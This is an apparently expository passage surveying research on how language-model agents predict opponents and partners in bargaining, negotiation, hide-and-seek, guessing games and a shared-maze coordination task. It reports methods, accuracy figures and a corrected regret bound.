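The bargaining forecasts improved steadily, while the negotiation forecasts started high and improved less. This may be partly because negotiation games are short. They contain about 1.3 accept-or-reject decisions on average, compared with about three in bargaining, so 16 games supply at most about 20 rows for negotiation and 50 for bargaining.

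The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, yet a seller deciding whether to raise the price needs to know if the chance of acceptance is 80% or 40%. An AUC of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that the predictor can tell attractive offers from unattractive ones, but weaker evidence that a subject agent could compute a best response from the predictor's probabilities.

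The predictor has to name the amount of the next offer. After 16 bargaining games, its typical error on a $10,000 split was $473 with the Observer, 14% less than the $552 without it. In negotiation the Observer made no clear difference, because the earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

### What the other agents contribute

With no past games, the predictor reached 0.67 in bargaining and up to 0.81 in negotiation. These results came entirely from the source agents and the game itself, since most agents accept a generous offer and refuse a poor one.

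The 13 source agents work much like a candidate set. Their rows record how various agents behave, and the new agent's rows help the predictor judge which of those patterns to follow. The predictor never computes a posterior, though. It can combine one agent's reaction to low offers with another's reaction to delay, and correct both where the new agent has behaved differently, so it doesn't have to choose among 13 behaviours or average them. None of the 91 agents was among the source agents, so the study also tests prediction under misspecification, which most experiments with influence diagrams avoided. Shapira and colleagues did not vary the number of source agents or how much they differed, so the study doesn't show whether 13 varied agents are better than 3,000 rows from a single one.

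The identity columns mark which rows belong to the agent that the predictor has to predict. Removing them lowered the AUC after 16 games from 0.831 to 0.779 in bargaining and from 0.826 to 0.817 in negotiation. In bargaining, this was a larger drop than from removing the Observer (0.791) and about the same as from removing all the numbers that describe the game (0.778). In negotiation, removing the game's numbers lowered the AUC much more, to 0.615.

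Even without the identity columns, the bargaining forecasts scored well above 0.666 with 16 past games, whereas the full method scored 0.666 with none. Perhaps the predictor could still find the relevant rows by their settings. Each stage of the contest used at most five versions of each game, so an agent's past games and test games often had the same sums and cost of delay. The results are therefore for new games under familiar conditions. An agent could be much harder to predict under unfamiliar conditions, as with the AI system whose patients started taking a second drug.

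### Prompting against training

After 16 games, direct prompting trailed the best version of the table method by 6.1 AUC points (one point is 0.01) in bargaining and 6.7 in negotiation. It predicted offers even less well, and in bargaining its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the modelled agent's average offer.

Two differences between the methods could explain this. First, the prompted model saw only the new agent's games, while the table method could also use the source agents. This fits the negotiation results, where direct prompting started at the level of guessing and gained 30 points from 16 games, while the table method with Qwen3 gained four. Second, the prompted model had to give an answer, and a language model's answer can be less accurate than a prediction made from its internal activations. When Shapira and colleagues used Gemma's own probability of "accept"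 as the forecast, its AUC was 0.548 in bargaining and 0.403 in negotiation, where it did worse than guessing. Adding the same model's internal activations to the game's numbers raised the bargaining AUC from 0.756 to 0.793, while adding its answer raised it only to 0.767.

The comparison was hard on prompting, because Gemini had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. In a small trial with five agents per game, Shapira and colleagues let it reason for up to 2,000 tokens:

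| Game and past games | Gemini without reasoning | Gemini with reasoning | Table method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, 0 | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| Bargaining, 8 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| Bargaining, 16 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.881 |
| Negotiation, 0 | 0.492 | 0.700 | 0.623 |
| Negotiation, 8 | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.771 |
| Negotiation, 16 | 0.720 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

Reasoning helped in bargaining and in negotiation with a stranger, but it lowered the scores in negotiation when the model had past games to read. With so few agents, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, cheap model of 2025, and a stronger one might close the gap, though the advantage of having thousands of other agents' decisions to compare with would remain unless the prompt included those too.

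### Playing well without predicting well

An agent's score is a poor measure of how well it predicts. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) distinguishes the two using a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse.

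The language models played against programs whose workings Xie and colleagues knew exactly. Some were simple, such as one that repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one. Others formed beliefs about the language model. A level-0 program estimates how often the model chooses 1. A level-1 program allows for a model that may be estimating frequencies too, and a level-2 program allows for both level-0 and level-1 opponents. In every round, the simulation gives the program's belief (its probability that the model will choose 1) and the probability that the program will choose 1. Xie and colleagues could therefore check a model's forecast against the true probability instead of a single observed choice.

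A seeker can win more with a less accurate forecast, because the best choice given a forecast depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%. Suppose the program will choose 1 with probability 55%. A seeker that forecasts 95% makes the right choice, although its squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of only 0.0025 but gives the seeker no reason to prefer either choice.

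Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of the best choice. Before this training, the model averaged −13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker against the level-2 program, and −14.4 as hider. Afterwards it averaged +2.3 and −1.2. A second version, trained to write down the opponent's strategy and next choice before making its own, also played better. On six recorded matches, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, which was better than the 0.168 before training but worse than the 0.052 from always forecasting 50%.

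A model does not necessarily base its choice on the prediction it writes, either. When the untrained model wrote out its reasoning as seeker, it always chose the action it had just called best, but that action was the right reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds.

Next, Xie and colleagues trained the small model to forecast the probabilities directly. When they also told it the program's type, settings and starting values, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for always forecasting 50%. On new matches, withholding this information raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving it out of half of the training examples reduced the model's error from 0.049 to 0.034 when it had only the history. The gain came from the level-1 and level-2 programs, while forecasts of the level-0 program got worse.

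#### The same gap in GPT-5.4

Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Given the exact rules by which a program updates its beliefs, GPT-5.4 forecast the program's next choice to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Without the rules or the program's identity, its mean squared error over 24 matches was 0.064. Asking it to state the program's belief before forecasting gave 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance. The stated beliefs had an error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 from always answering 50%. A predictor trained on such histories had a forecast error of 0.019. As in the bargaining study, the trained predictor had learned from other matches, while the prompted model saw only the current one.

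In the last test, GPT-5.4 received the program's true belief at each decision. The table compares this with the beliefs that GPT-5.4 had inferred for itself, over the same 54 decisions from six matches:

| Belief used | Mean squared error of the forecast | Decisions with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred by GPT-5.4 | 0.043 | 36 of 54 |
| True belief, supplied | 0.015 | 52 of 54 |

GPT-5.4 made much worse choices with beliefs taken from other matches than with the true ones, so it was using the content of the beliefs, not just reacting to being given a number.

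This test of using a belief is easy. If the program is the seeker and expects a 1, it will probably choose 1, so a hider only needs to choose 0. Inferring what the program expects from ten rounds of play is harder, for the same reason that a short history leaves many policy trees possible. The experiment is small, has only two actions, and doesn't show whether the stronger models released since GPT-5.4 infer beliefs any better.

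### Rehearsing a negotiation

A subject agent can also use a language model to play the part of the opponent. Counting past moves, as Brown's fictitious play does, is useless in a negotiation conducted in free text, because hardly any message occurs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, replace the counts with a language model that imitates the opponent. Before each of its messages, the subject agent does the following:

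1. Give a language model the record of all earlier negotiations with this opponent. Ask it to summarise the opponent's habits and then to reply as the opponent would. If it is unsure, it should assume the reply that is best for the subject agent.
2. Think of five different strategies, such as splitting the difference or matching the opponent's concessions, and write a message for each.
3. For each message, play out the rest of the negotiation, with the imitation answering for the opponent.
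4. Send the message that earned the most in the simulation.

The optimism in step 1 makes the subject agent try messages whose effect it doesn't know, and the agent can correct a mistake in the next negotiation. In a single encounter with a stranger, the agent would risk the same mistakes with no later negotiation in which to correct them.

Liu and colleagues tested the simulation method in repeated price negotiations and in a game in which two agents swap resources that they value differently. The plain models had the full record of earlier negotiations and were told to learn from it, but in most pairings they did no better in the last five of 20 negotiations than in the first five. Liu and colleagues compared the simulation method with several alternatives in both roles of both games, using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as the subject agent's model. The simulation method brought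 the largest gain over the plain model in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

With Qwen3 as buyer, the gain was more than twice that of the next best method, but with Qwen3 as seller it was only 2% larger than the gain from asking a model to judge the five messages without any simulation. Many of the differences are within the reported margins of error, so the consistent ranking is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

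Variety among the messages also mattered, because an accurate forecast of the opponent's replies helps little if the subject agent has only one kind of message to try. When the agent wrote its five messages independently instead of starting from five strategies, the messages were more alike, and the simulation brought smaller gains in 11 of 12 comparisons. In three cases the agent did worse than with no simulation.

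With Gemini as the base model, rehearsing four candidate messages took about 11 times as many tokens as running the plain model, and rehearsing ten took about 29 times as many. Going from two candidates to four almost tripled the gain, but going from four to ten hardly increased it.

#### How much does a wrong imitation cost?

Liu and colleagues bound the loss from planning against an imperfect imitation of the opponent. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the imitation's probabilities at the opponent's step h are wrong by at most ε_h in total variation (the amount of probability that would have to move between replies to make the imitation's distribution match the opponent's). They state that the subject agent loses at most the sum of the ε_h.

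The printed bound is too small by a factor of two. Suppose the opponent replies once, and the subject agent earns 1 if the opponent accepts. The true chance of acceptance is 50% after message A and 32% after message B. The imitation predicts 40% and 42%, so each prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points. The subject agent therefore sends message B and earns 0.18 less on average than it would with message A, although the maximum loss under the printed bound is 0.10. The correct bound is 2Σε_h, because the imitation can underrate the better message and overrate the worse one, and the two errors add up.

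In a ten-step negotiation, the opponent takes five of the steps. If the imitation is wrong by 10 percentage points at each of them, the corrected limit is 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1, the whole range of rewards. As with the earlier bound for policy trees, the guarantee is informative only when the model of the opponent is already very good. The bound does grow more slowly than Pan and colleagues' formula, because it is proportional to the number of steps rather than to the square of the horizon.

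### The opponent's reasoning as a graph

The imitation in Liu and colleagues' method is a single prompt, so nobody can inspect how it gets from the record to a reply. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, have the language model build an explicit model of the opponent first and predict from it afterwards. The model is a causal graph, a drawing in which arrows run from each factor to whatever it influences:

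1. Start with an arrow from everything the subject agent can observe to the opponent's next action.
2. After each action by the opponent, ask the language model to explain what may have led to it. Extract the steps in between, such as a belief that the others will bid low, and add them to the graph as middle nodes.
3. If a new node means the same as an old one, merge them and add 1 to the old node's count. Keep only the middle nodes with the highest counts.
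4. To predict, work through the graph from the observations to the action. At each node, the language model infers a value from the nodes before it, with the help of similar examples from earlier play with this opponent.
5. If the prediction turns out to be right, store all its steps as new examples.

Step 5 can store bad reasoning, because a prediction may be right by luck or for the wrong reason, and its steps then become examples for the next prediction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows are the language model's guesses from observation and may not match how the opponent decides.

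In one test game, players choose a number from 1 to 100, and the one closest to 80% of the average wins. The subject agents and their opponents all ran on GPT-4o but were prompted to reason in different ways. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, SOM won 53% of the time. The best rival method, which reasons explicitly about how many steps ahead the others are thinking, won 45%, and GPT-4o without special prompting won 8%. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, SOM survived 7.8 rounds on average and the same rival 7.1.

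Cao and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time in the guessing game. The middle column shows how far the predicted numbers were from the real ones:

| Version | Deviation of predictions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
| With middle nodes | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely confirmed nodes removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples (the full method) | 25.3% | 61% |

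The direct arrows brought most of the improvement in prediction, but most of the improvement in winning came with the middle nodes. In this game a small shift in a guess can decide who is closest, so winnings need not rise in proportion to accuracy. The middle nodes may also have helped the subject agent choose its own number in ways that the deviation doesn't measure.

A graph that one model builds of an opponent can help another model predict and play against that opponent. When the small model Llama-3-8B loaded the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built for an opponent, its predictions deviated by 46%, compared with 76% when it reasoned step by step without them. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 7% to 31%. A subject agent with a short history could start from another agent's record of the same opponent.

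### Unlike partners in a maze

Language-model agents can talk, so partners who have never met can agree on a convention instead of guessing it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this by giving two agents copies of the same 6-by-6 maze. About half of the cells are hidden on each copy, but the two copies together show every cell. The agents had to agree on every move and could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns. Another language model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score is the share of the shortest path that the pair covered, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75.

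Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on a task with a map, each model both alone and with a copy of itself. Nearly all did worse with the copy. Even when working alone, about a third did worse if the map came as two half-hidden versions instead of one complete one. Other models combined the halves well alone but did worse when another agent had the second half.

A common cause was that the agents did not agree on what words referred to. In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, the first agent wrote (1,2) for row 1, column 2, and the second read it as column 1, row 2. The start and goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same cell, so neither message revealed the mistake. Even two copies of the same model can't rely on sharing a convention that neither has stated.

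When the partners were different models, the score depended on which one wrote first. The strong model o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini began. o3's opening message set out a coordinate system, gave its starting position and requested the cells it was missing. In the published example where gpt-4.1-mini began, the opening message only explained its symbols. o3 then partly copied that format and no longer tried to piece together the whole map. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to follow its partner's convention, and the agent will do so even when the convention is bad.

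Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each did better when paired with a copy of themselves than with each other. The odds of any disagreement were also lower between copies, at 0.60 times those for pairs of different models. The experiment measures how far a pair got, not how well either agent predicted the other, so a low score may also come from misreading the map or giving in to a partner's mistake.

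Davidson and colleagues used the effect of the first message in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening and a weaker one then takes over. A single message from o3 considerably improved the results of both weak models they tried, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze and couldn't reveal the route. Starting with two weak models and later replacing one with o3 worked less well, and o3 recovered less the longer the two had been talking.
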